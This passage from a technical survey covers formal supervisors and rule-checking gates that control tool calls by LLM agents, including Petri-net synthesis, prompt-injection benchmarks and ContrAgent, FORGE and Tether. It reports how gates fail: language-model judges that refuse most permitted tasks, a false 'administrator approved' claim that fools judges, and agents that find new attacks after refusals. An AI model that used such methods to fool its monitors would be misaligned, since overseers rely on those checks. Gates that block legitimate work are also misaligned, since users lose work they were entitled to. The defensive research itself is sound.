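The approval place is an example of a *monitor place*, a place that engineers add to a net to enforce a rule. Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues (1996), in *Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, showed how to compute such places for any rule that limits a weighted sum of marks. The two coding agents that both need files A and B provide an example. They deadlock only if agent 1 holds just A while agent 2 holds just B. Let x and y be the numbers of marks in the places that represent these two situations. The rule is then x + y ≤ 1. To enforce it, add a place whose number of marks, c, always satisfies

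x + y + c = 1.

An event that raises x or y must remove a mark from the new place, and an event that lowers either must return one. Each agent therefore removes the mark when it takes its first file and returns the mark when it takes its second. This is the same supervisor that the earlier state search produced.

For a set of rules, the calculation is one matrix multiplication, D_c = −LD_p. The matrix D_p records how each transition changes the number of marks in each original place, L contains the weights in the rules, and D_c gives the arrows to and from the new monitor places. Yamalidou and colleagues need only five monitor places for the cat and mouse in the maze, one per room, if the supervisor can close every door.

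But the method does not look ahead. When one door has to stay open, the method needs a stricter rule, worked out by hand beforehand, under which rooms 1, 2 and 4 together hold at most one animal. A monitor place also doesn't ensure agents can finish, since they may use up a budget before the task is done. Gu and Zhu therefore still need the full deletion procedure for release freezes.

The inequality counts marks, so each mark must correspond to one real decision. Suppose a person approves a $500 transfer and it succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent may ask again, and poorly designed software may issue a second authorisation for the same approval. Xu and colleagues gave models from three families high-risk tasks with uncertain outcomes of this kind. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the model proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after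 a timeout. When software checked only whether each authorisation code was new, it issued a fresh code every time. Keeping a permanent record of the approval prevented all the repeated payments and other repeated effects, provided the outside service also recognised a retry as the same request.

An approval mark also doesn't show how carefully the person considered the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent were each asked, partway through a session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, so a harness that counted approvals perfectly would have executed the command in the remaining cases.

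### A release process that no supervisor could make safe

The release agent's net has 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order, and it can start a rollout once the reviewer has approved the patch. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. A run is finished when the release is live, when the patch fails its checks or its review, or when the agent aborts a rollout.

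Gu and Zhu computed the most permissive supervisor for five versions of this process. In the one-phase versions, a release goes live as soon as the rollout is complete. In the table, a state is "safe" if uncontrollable events alone cannot break the rule from there.

| Version | Reachable states | Safe | Safe and nonblocking | Reached under supervision | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
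| One phase; harness can refuse completion | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
| The same, and the agent can abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| The same, but harness cannot refuse completion | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| Two phases; harness cannot refuse completion | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

In the first two versions, a freeze never ends. If an incident occurs while the agent holds an unused approval, the run can never finish, so the supervisor prevents all approvals. The third version lets freezes end, which makes deployment possible.

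But the third version assumes that the harness can refuse the completion of a rollout. In reality, the deployment infrastructure completes a rollout without any further call from the agent. The fourth version corrects this, and the numbers show what happens:

- Two of the 30 states already break the rule.
- Two more have a rollout under way. An incident followed by completion would break the rule, and the harness could refuse neither event. The agent might abort the rollout, but it might not do so in time. Deleting these four states leaves 26.
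- The agent can now never use an approval, so the two states in which it holds one are dead ends. Deleting them leaves 24.
- In four of those, a release is live or the agent has aborted a rollout. The agent can no longer reach these states, so 20 remain.

No safe supervisor allows this agent to deploy, even one that ignores the nonblocking requirement. The fifth version changes the process so that completing a rollout only stages the release, and a separate *publish* step makes it live. The harness can block *publish* until the freeze ends. The supervisor has to exclude only the two states that break the rule, and the supervised agent can reach all of the other 30.

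The computation therefore found a fault in the deployment process, which better rules for the agent could not have fixed. The first states it deleted were those with a rollout under way, which showed where the fault was. A careful engineer could probably find this fault by hand in a model of 30 states. The method would be more useful for a process too large to inspect, but Gu and Zhu have not tried it on one.

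Synthesis can succeed even when the design is useless. For the fourth version, the algorithm returns a safe and nonblocking supervisor, but that supervisor prevents the reviewer from approving anything, so every finished run ends in a failed check or a rejected patch. A real harness cannot stop a person from approving. When Gu and Zhu also made the results of checks and reviews uncontrollable, the algorithm correctly found that no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists for this version, while the two-phase design still worked.

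In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in robot supervisors made by reactive synthesis. The robots' tasks ranged from making coffee to flying a quadcopter. Under one formulation of fairness for actions the robot may retry, synthesis could return a controller that met its formal specification but entered a loop from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software now searches every finished controller for deadlocks and such loops before it generates code for the robot. Designers of an agent harness could similarly check whether each outcome they want, such as a published release, is still reachable.

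### When a refused agent tries again

A language-model agent can try again after a refusal, so each refusal may lead to another model call. Gu and Zhu call this a *replanning loop*. In each state, the agent proposes each action with a fixed probability. If the harness refuses the action, the state stays the same and the agent chooses again with the same probabilities. A supervisor's *intrusiveness* is the expected number of refusals, or of model calls, before the run ends, plus any penalty for how it ends.

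The most permissive supervisor is not always the least intrusive. In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a side room first. From the room, it can go to the goal or cause a fault, and only the fault is forbidden. The agent proposes entering the room with probability a when it is at the start, and proposes the fault with probability b when it is in the room. A repeated injected instruction to cause the fault could make b very high.

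The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, because the room itself is safe, and then refuses the fault as often as the agent proposes it. Getting out of the room takes 1/(1 − b) model calls on average. The expected total is therefore

1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter supervisor refuses to let the agent enter the room. The agent then needs an average of

1/(1 − a)

calls to propose the direct route. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the most permissive supervisor needs 6 calls on average and the stricter one needs 2. If b rises to 0.99, the figures are 51 and 2, and there is no upper limit to the gap. The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls whenever b is greater than a.

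If the harness limits retries, runs that exceed the limit fail or are interrupted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model gate that stops the agent and calls a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Under the three-refusal limit, the most permissive supervisor in the example would interrupt about 36% of runs when b is 0.9, and the stricter one would interrupt 12.5%.

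Gu and Zhu show how to compute a supervisor that minimizes the expected number of model calls. Let J(M) be the lowest expected number of model calls still needed from state M. This number is 1 + J(M′) if the supervisor admits a call that leads to state M′, and 1 + J(M) if it refuses the call. The supervisor should therefore refuse a safe call exactly when J(M′) is greater than J(M). When several supervisors achieve the same minimum, this rule gives the most permissive one.

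Such a supervisor only removes permissions from the ordinary one, so it stays safe even if the estimated probabilities are wrong. But wrong estimates may make it slow. Suppose the designers believe that a is 0.5 and b is 0.99, when the true values are 0.99 and 0.01. They would choose the stricter supervisor, which would need 100 calls on average instead of 2.

The same calculation can determine whether the release agent's tests and scan should run in a fixed order. Suppose that when the tests have run but the scan has not, the agent demands a premature rollout with probability h at each proposal. If h exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, the least intrusive supervisor makes the agent run the scan first, so it never reaches the state in which it makes these demands. One monitor place is enough to enforce this order. At h = 0.9, the demands add an average of 4.4 refusals per run under the most permissive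 supervisor and 1.2 under the least intrusive one. At h = 0.98, the averages are 24.4 and 1.2. If the demands are equally likely after either check, changing the order doesn't help. These probabilities are illustrations, and Gu and Zhu did not measure them on a real agent.

Gu and Zhu's formulas also assume that refusals do not change what the agent proposes, so the harness must not reveal which calls the supervisor permits. But developers of real systems have good reason to explain refusals. In a test of 100 tasks under attack, Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed 9 with the basic refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when the reason for the refusal guided their next plan. Anthropic also returns a reason with each refusal. For many agents, a useful explanation may save more calls than a stricter supervisor would, but the formulas do not apply to agents that learn from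 explanations.

Explanations also carry a risk. An injected instruction could make the agent test a protected action, learn something from the refusal, and pass it on through a permitted call. Gu and Zhu's safety guarantee holds whatever the agent learns from refusals, because it covers every possible sequence of proposals.

### A simulated attack without a language model

Gu and Zhu also simulated prompt injection on the release process, using a script in place of a language model. The script normally proposed the correct next step, but with probability q an injected instruction made it propose the rollout immediately, and with probability 0.15 it proposed a legitimate step two places too early. They varied q from 0 to 0.5 and ran 10,000 episodes at each value, with at most 60 proposals per episode.

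Gu and Zhu compared three designs. With no gate, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment even when q was 0, because the script sometimes proposed the rollout before the review. The second design used a simulated classifier that missed either 10% or 30% of injected proposals. It reduced unauthorised deployments, but the rate was still about 15% when q was 0, because they assumed that the classifier never blocked a proposal that was merely early. With the harness, there were no unauthorised deployments at any value of q, and the script completed every task. In addition to the injected proposals, the harness refused about 1.5 legitimate but early ones per episode.

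The zero follows from the net, which does not enable a rollout without an approval. The simulation therefore shows that the code works as intended, but it is little evidence about real agents. After a refusal, the script always carried on with the next step, whereas a language model might give up. The script also acted as the reviewer and always approved, and no incidents occurred, so the attack tested only whether the net enabled the rollout and never needed the synthesized supervisor.

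How often an injection succeeds depends heavily on the model. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. Attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to its tools. The attacks included data theft, fraud and phishing. Some such attacks need only a permitted call with a malicious argument, which would pass Gu and Zhu's net unless the validator caught it.

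### How far the harness covers several agents

The safety result applies to several agents in principle. Each transition has an owner, and the interface maps an agent's proposal only to that agent's transitions. The harness handles proposals one at a time, so two agents can't both take the last mark for a lock. The result then holds for the running system if the net tracks it accurately and nothing bypasses the harness.

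The worked example, however, has only one agent, so it does not test competition for shared resources. Such competition led to frequent deadlocks when Hasan and BusiReddyGari had language models act as dining philosophers. Synthesis could prevent these deadlocks, as the monitor place for the two files does, but only if the computation remains feasible. The release net has 32 reachable states, and ten independent copies would have 32¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹⁵. Gu and Zhu leave to future work methods that compute the supervisor for a large net in parts.

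They also leave partial observation to future work. Their supervisor always has the full state of the net, which is harder to arrange when several companies run the agents. For example, news that another company has frozen its service might not reach the publishing company's harness in time.

The results on intrusiveness cover even less. The replanning loop uses one set of probabilities per state for all agents. How often an agent retries while waiting for a lock depends on how long another agent holds it, but the loop has no measure of how long a model call or a piece of work takes. Gu and Zhu suggest that two subagents could run the tests and the scan. But their simple formula for the order of two actions applies only if the harness could admit no other agent action in the meantime, which excludes a team with a third agent working on something else.

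An agent may also pass its authority to a helper. In a Petri net, designers could represent this by moving a mark from the agent's place to the helper's, so that they cannot both use it. Xu and colleagues' system follows the same principle by deducting or reserving part of an agent's allowance when the agent delegates an approved action. None of their 282 test actions exceeded its allowance through delegation, even when a helper delegated again.

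Bollig and colleagues propose deriving monitors from their plans, which already describe the messages between several agents, to enforce safety rules on what the language models do.

### Checking a plan for several robots

Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, tested discrete-event models on teams of up to four robots. They do not compute a supervisor. Their system checks a complete plan before the robots start, as follows:

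1. A language model reads a description of the product and of what each robot can do. It writes a plan that assigns tasks to robots and states which tasks must finish before others start.
2. Software converts the plan into an automaton with a start event and a completion event for each task. The automaton includes every order in which parallel tasks could run.
3. A language model helps translate written safety rules into *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An expert checks the result, and software turns each rule into an automaton with violation states.
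4. The software searches the combined automata for a violation. If it finds one, it sends the rule and the offending sequence to the language model, which revises the plan. The model has up to five attempts.

One kind of rule sets an order, written ¬b U a, which means that b does not happen until a has happened. The other kind, written G ¬(c ∧ d), means that c and d never happen at the same time. In the smallest scenario, two robots put a gear and a pin together, and the pin has to move first. An unsafe plan allowed the gear to move before the pin, and the repaired plan prevented this.

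Lim and colleagues ran 20 trials of each scenario with GPT-5. For comparison, they also had the same model plan with the written rules but without the formal checks. The table shows the share of safety rules that the final plans satisfied.

| Robots, parts and rules | Without checks | With checks | Average repair attempts | Average checking time | States searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 50.00% | 92.50% | 1.8 | 0.10 s | 170 |
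| 3, 4 and 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1.53 s | 1,378 |
| 4, 6 and 4 | 50.00% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 25.46 s | 14,618 |

The checks helped in every scenario, but the language model sometimes failed to repair its plan. The share of entirely safe plans may be lower than these percentages, because one broken rule makes a plan unsafe. In the largest scenario, 86.25% of the 80 rule checks passed and 11 failed, so between 3 and 11 of the 20 final plans broke at least one rule. The factory could refuse to run those plans, but then it would not make the product.

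A supervisor could enforce both kinds of rule while the robots work, by delaying the start of a task. For the gear and the pin, it would block the gear from moving until the pin had moved, and the language model would not have to revise the plan. This fails if the plan makes the pin wait for the gear. Synthesis would then find no supervisor that can complete the plan safely, and the language model would still have to write a new plan.

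An advance check also covers only the events in the plan's automaton, which are the start and completion of each task. It therefore misses failures such as a dropped part or a robot breakdown. Lim and colleagues plan to add checks that run during operation to catch unexpected events. They also intend to divide verification between parts of a factory, because a single central checker may become impractical in a large plant.

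## Rule checkers for tool calls and the limits of refusal

Gu and Zhu's harness computes its supervisor from a model of the plant, but most other gates for tool calls are *rule checkers*, which test each proposed call against hand-written rules and some record of the run. Like a supervisor, a rule checker acts mainly by refusing calls, and this limits the rules it can enforce.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

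*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds on two results about monitors for ordinary programs. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violations always happen at a definite point in the run, such as "send nothing after the user revokes access". In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that *edit automata*, which can also hold actions back and insert them later, can enforce more properties.

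Formally, let a policy P be the set of infinite action sequences it permits. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix u such that uy is outside P for every continuation y. Such a prefix is *bad*, because nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Ray considers a gate that examines each action before it takes effect, and makes two demands:

- *soundness*: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix;
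- *transparency*: if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate changes none of them.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands exactly when P is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise bad prefixes. The theorem assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every factual question in the policy, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list.

If P has these properties, the gate only has to refuse any action that would complete a bad prefix. If P is not a safety property, some forbidden infinite run has no bad prefix, so at every point it could still turn into a permitted run. A transparent gate must therefore allow each action in turn, and so allows the whole forbidden run.

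The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails in this way because a confirmation may still come after any unconfirmed payment. If the gate allows the payment, it cannot retract it later, and if it refuses, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both. For a language-model agent, that works only if the agent will confirm a payment that has not yet gone through. Ray shows that letting the gate replace one action with another does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

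The gate needs memory to enforce rules about quantities. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient, for example, requires a running total for every recipient and day. Designers may also want software to check whether a set of rules could ever refuse anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can always determine this if the rules use two counters that can decrease as well as increase. An algorithm does exist for a restricted language in which counters only increase and the rules compare each counter with a fixed limit. That language can still express spending caps, quotas, revocation and "log in before access".

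### Gates that have to judge meaning

Some rules depend on what a text means. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", a checker has to recognise personal data, and a language model acting as the judge will make mistakes. A stricter threshold reduces missed violations but increases false refusals. For a single decision with fixed information, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the lowest possible rate of false refusals for each rate of missed violations, and combining several judges that use the same information cannot lower it.

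Misses also accumulate over a run, as do the per-step risks that a probabilistic shield allows. If an agent attempts ten violations and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

Ray had 23 models judge 132 short texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection; 97 described ordinary user tasks and 35 described attackers' goals. Ray used half of the texts to set each judge's threshold and the other half to test it. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attackers' goals, every judge had to refuse everything, because the calibration method needs at least 19 examples of attackers' goals to certify that rate and each half contained only 17 or 18. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but refused 78.0% of the ordinary tasks.

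An attacker can also mislead the judge. When Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action, without changing the action itself, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

### How refusals change the evidence

Designers often test a gate on recordings of agents that ran without one. Ray shows how this can mislead with two hypothetical systems that behave identically when nothing refuses their calls. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Designers cannot tell the two apart from recordings of ungated runs, however many they collect, so they cannot use those recordings to determine how well a gate would work.

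Ray therefore also ran a small agent live on AgentDojo for 949 episodes per condition. The judges had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Gate | Share of calls refused | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it did so by refusing most calls. The 7B judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate test, Ray ran 389 cases with and without each gate. The 3B gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. The 7B gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the new successes to the agent's reactions to refusals, though chance may explain some of them if the agent's choices also vary from one run to the next.

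### Proving the harness code correct

A sound rule gives no protection if a bug in the surrounding software lets a call bypass it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) addresses this by proving properties of the agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. It represents the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of a declared type. The proof must show that the framework produces only effects that the policy permits, whatever action the procedure returns. The result therefore holds regardless of the model's training or goals.

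The proof compares the framework with an abstract model of safe behaviour. It establishes three facts:

1. The two start in corresponding states.
2. For every step the framework can take, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a corresponding effect, after which their states still correspond.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the framework's step.

If the abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, then by induction the framework is too. Moon and Varshney checked the theorem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and applied it to a small framework called PocketFlow. Language models wrote the specification and proofs. To keep the models from restating the code as its own specification, the researchers restricted the information available when the safety properties were written.

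Supervisory control makes the same pessimistic assumption about the agent, since a supervisor must keep the system safe whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes. But synthesis computes a policy, while containment verification checks that software obeys a policy someone has already chosen. A developer could use both, first computing the supervisor and then proving that the harness implements it.

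The guarantee also depends on complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. The guarantee does not cover flaws in Python, the operating system or the hardware. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let users gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The guarantee also does not cover properties of content, such as whether a permitted message is true.

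### Compiling rules into automata

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a rule checker close in form to supervisory control. Each rule is a *contract* that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limits. If something goes wrong, ContrAgent reports whether the assumption failed or the agent broke the guarantee.

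The conditions in a contract are facts that ordinary software can check, such as which tool the agent called, what an argument contains, or how many calls it has made. Temporal logic combines them into rules about order. The rule that a refund may come only after a policy check is

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund,

which means that either no refund happens until a check has happened, or no refund ever happens. The corresponding automaton has three states: *waiting*, *checked* and *violated*. In the waiting state, a check leads to *checked* and a refund leads to *violated*. Once the automaton reaches *checked*, refunds are legal.

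When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent does the following:

1. It evaluates every condition on the call, using the counters as they would stand afterwards.
2. It advances the automata for each contract.
3. If a contract has become impossible to satisfy, it refuses the call, restores the previous state, and tells the agent which contract the call broke and, where possible, what to do instead.
4. Otherwise it executes the call, then checks the result before passing it to the agent.

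If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a $50 refund, step 3 refuses it even if the policy check has taken place.

To save computation, ContrAgent rewrites the formula after every event instead of building each automaton in full. It reports a violation when the formula simplifies to "false". These reports are always correct, but they can come later than when the violation became inevitable.

In line with Ray's theorem, ContrAgent cannot enforce "every refund is eventually confirmed" by refusing calls. It tracks the obligation as open, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the confirmation never comes. It can enforce the stricter rule that the next call after a refund must be the confirmation, by refusing every other call, but the agent may still stop without confirming.

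ContrAgent also checks whether all the contracts in a library can hold at once. This check is weaker than the test for nonconflicting supervisors. The earlier guards for files A and B would pass it, because both hold if one agent finishes before the other starts. But the agents would still deadlock if each took one file.

### How well the contracts worked

ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, and two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with the company, so independent tests would be valuable. The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks in each area.

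| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Language-model judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judge both achieved safety largely by refusing permitted tasks. When a procedure had ten or more constraints, prompted agents completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agents completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although the share of permitted tasks its agents completed fell from 90% to 68%.

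These conditions favoured ContrAgent. SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured tree of constraints, and the researchers compiled their contracts from that tree. A company's policy document is rarely so precise. ContrAgent also did worse on recorded runs, detecting 75.1% of the 5,435 in which agents had broken a procedure. Correcting its most influential condition raised the rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining violations fell outside what the contracts covered. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, ContrAgent detected only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The 98% in the live test is therefore weak evidence of how many violations the same contracts would catch elsewhere.

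To test ContrAgent against prompt injection, the researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models. ContrAgent treated a value, such as an email address, as untrusted if it came from a tool result and the user had not mentioned it. It refused any call with side effects whose target was untrusted and outside the set of legitimate targets for the task. This reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false refusals in 0.8% of harmless cases. When the researchers also derived contracts from the recorded attacks, the attack success rate fell to 1.7%. But they tested those contracts on the same attacks, so the lower figure doesn't predict performance on new ones.

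Even the 5.3% depends on information that a real harness would rarely have, because the researchers took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions. The replay also counted an attack as stopped at the first refusal, but Ray's results suggest that some agents would have tried something else after a refusal. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent or changed its written answer. The other 18% used calls with legitimate argument values, so the checker had nothing to flag.

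Rules that are not tailored to a task can often fire on harmless runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also replays recorded runs, from the AgentDojo and STAC benchmarks. Its generic obligations fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to a summary in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). The study concludes that enforcing rules about history first requires reliable records of where data came from.

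The same contracts can grade finished runs. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. But no task had four successful attempts that were all free of procedural violations. Most of this gap came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, 19% to 59% of tasks passed. A count of violations is therefore hard to interpret unless it shows which rules the agent broke.

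### Other rule checkers

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. In tests on risky code, such rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions. OpenAI's o1 could also write the rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules found only 70.96% of the hazards.

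*ProbGuard* (2025), from the same group, tries to predict violations. It learns from past runs how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another, and represents this as a Markov chain. It can then intervene when the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe situation is too high. It doesn't need a hand-written plant model, but its predictions depend on the agent continuing to behave as it did in those runs.

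Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. It translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to test whether the call would break them. If so, it makes the model rewrite part of the call, or the whole call when the model's provider does not expose the necessary probabilities. The rules can refer to earlier calls and to live data, such as who owns an order. On customer-service tasks, agents based on open-weight models complied with the rules in 37.79% of cases without safeguards, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C also raised the share of tasks completed in compliance with the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%.

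FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues' *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), is the best suited to teams of agents. It records events in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A rule can then forbid an external email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, even if the information passed through several agents. FORGE does not need to order events that did not influence each other, whereas the supervisors described earlier put all events in a single sequence.

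Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a multi-agent system for monitoring drug safety. Agents restricted only by prompt instructions made 40 unauthorised accesses to US Food and Drug Administration data in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 trials still produced the right answer, though running time rose by about 20%. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence lowered successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. One likely reason for this drop in completed tasks is that FORGE assumes every model output depends on everything in the model's context, so one untrusted document can affect all later actions.

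Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) checks shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It first runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network requests. It infers from the system calls what the command did, such as copying a secret file, and then keeps or discards the changes. Security labels follow the data from file to file, so Tether refuses to upload a harmless-looking report once the agent has copied secrets into it.

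On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose effects it could model and wrongly interfered with 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, a language-model gate, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interfered with 9.7% of the harmless runs. But Sistla and colleagues had refined Tether's policy on runs from these benchmarks, so the comparison may favor Tether. The figures also exclude attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

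| System | What it remembers | What it guarantees | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current event and its context | No formal guarantee | Rules for one agent |
| ProbGuard | The current situation and learned probabilities | An estimate of risk | A model of one agent |
| Agent-C | All calls and results, plus live tool data | No call breaks the written rules | Rules for one agent |
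| FORGE | A graph of events and possible influences | No forbidden action executes, if the graph is accurate and nothing bypasses the monitor | One graph covers them all |
| Tether | Security labels on files, hosts and the agent's context | Machine-checked proofs for runs of any length, if it infers effects correctly | Future work |
| ContrAgent | Progress through each contract, plus counters | The same verdict every time for the same run | Other agents count as environment |

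### A violation that arrives as a result

In Ray's theorem, the gate can refuse every action in the policy, so controllability is not an issue. It becomes one when a rule also covers the results of actions. Suppose the rule is that a team of agents must never spend more than $100 in total on cloud computing. Each job costs $10, $20 or $30, and the provider reports the cost only when the job finishes.

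The team has spent $80 when an agent asks to start another job. A ContrAgent contract with this rule would allow the call, because the call doesn't break it and the job might cost only $10, which would keep the total within the limit. If the job costs $30, the total reaches $110, and the contract can't prevent the overspend because it has already allowed the call. If three agents start jobs at the same time and each costs $30, the total reaches $170.

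ContrAgent refuses a call if no possible continuation could satisfy the contract. A synthesized supervisor refuses a call if some sequence of uncontrollable events could break the rule. For the budget, let s be the amount spent and n the number of jobs running. Synthesis deletes every state from which the bills still to come could take the total over $100. The surviving states are those in which

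s + 30n ≤ 100.

The supervisor therefore allows a new job only if s + 30(n + 1) ≤ 100. At the start, three jobs can run at once. With $70 spent and nothing running, one more job can start. With $80 spent, none can, so the last $20 goes unused.

An experienced designer could have written this stricter rule by hand, and a checker with suitable counters could enforce it. Synthesis adds a systematic way to find the rule and a proof that no weaker one is safe. Synthesis is more useful when the danger is several events ahead, as with the release that could go live during a freeze. Gu and Zhu point out that AgentSpec and ProbGuard do not compute such a policy from a model with uncontrollable events.

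Tether avoids the problem for local files. It runs a command before deciding whether to keep the changes, so it can in effect refuse the result. It can't do this for a job on another company's servers once the request has gone out.

### Rules are cheaper to write than plant models

Designers of rule checkers can reply that few teams will build a plant model, because the teams would have to list every outcome that matters to safety, including rare ones, and update the list as tools change. Companies usually already have written policies, which a language model can translate into formal rules for a person to review. These rules are also easy to reuse. Xiao and colleagues applied one library of contracts to recordings from 23 models, and the library wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of them.

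Writing rules still takes work. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. But a plant model would not remove this work, because synthesis needs a specification too.

The reply is most convincing for rules that only an agent's own call can break, such as "refund only after a policy check". A checker can enforce these without looking ahead, as it can the rule that deployments never outnumber approvals, so it would be just as permissive as a supervisor computed for safety alone. For safety, designers therefore need to model only the events relevant to rules that an uncontrollable event could break. They also need a model to guarantee that the agents can always finish.

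For the budget, that model can be very small, since the supervisor needs only the number of running jobs, the amount spent and the highest possible price of a job. The model also has to be accurate. If the provider starts charging up to $50 for a job and the model still uses the old maximum, the supervisor will keep allowing jobs that could take the team over its limit.

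## When a guarantee about the model holds for the real agents

An outdated price makes the budget supervisor unsafe even though its proof is still valid. Every proof about a supervisor has this limit because it covers only a model of the plant. Gu and Zhu explain what else must be true for a proof about their Petri net to hold for the running system, which includes the language model, the harness, the tools and the services those tools use.

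### The transfer theorem

A running system has too many states to list, since each one includes every file, credential and message. Let x be such a concrete state and M a marking of the net. Gu and Zhu call x safe if the system has executed no unauthorised action. A relation R pairs each concrete state with the marking that describes it. They make four assumptions:

- **A1, correct start.** R pairs the system's initial state with the net's initial marking.
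- **A2, tracking.** When the system executes an admitted call, or the harness records an outside event, R pairs the new concrete state with the new marking. Internal steps, such as reasoning or drafting, leave the marking unchanged, and it must still describe the system afterwards.
- **A3, safety reflection.** If R pairs x with M, and M is not a forbidden marking, then x is safe.
- **A4, complete mediation.** No other kind of step occurs. Every consequential action that an agent causes has first passed the harness's checks, and the harness authenticates and records every outside event as an uncontrollable transition that the net enables at that point.

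Under these assumptions, a supervisor that is safe on the net keeps the running system in safe states, whatever the language model proposes. The proof is by induction. The marking describes the system at the start (A1). Each step is an admitted call, a recorded event or an internal step (A4), and the marking still describes the system after it (A2). The supervisor never lets the net reach a forbidden marking, so every concrete state the system reaches is safe (A3).

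Gu and Zhu show that each assumption is necessary by describing a system that violates only that one and becomes unsafe.
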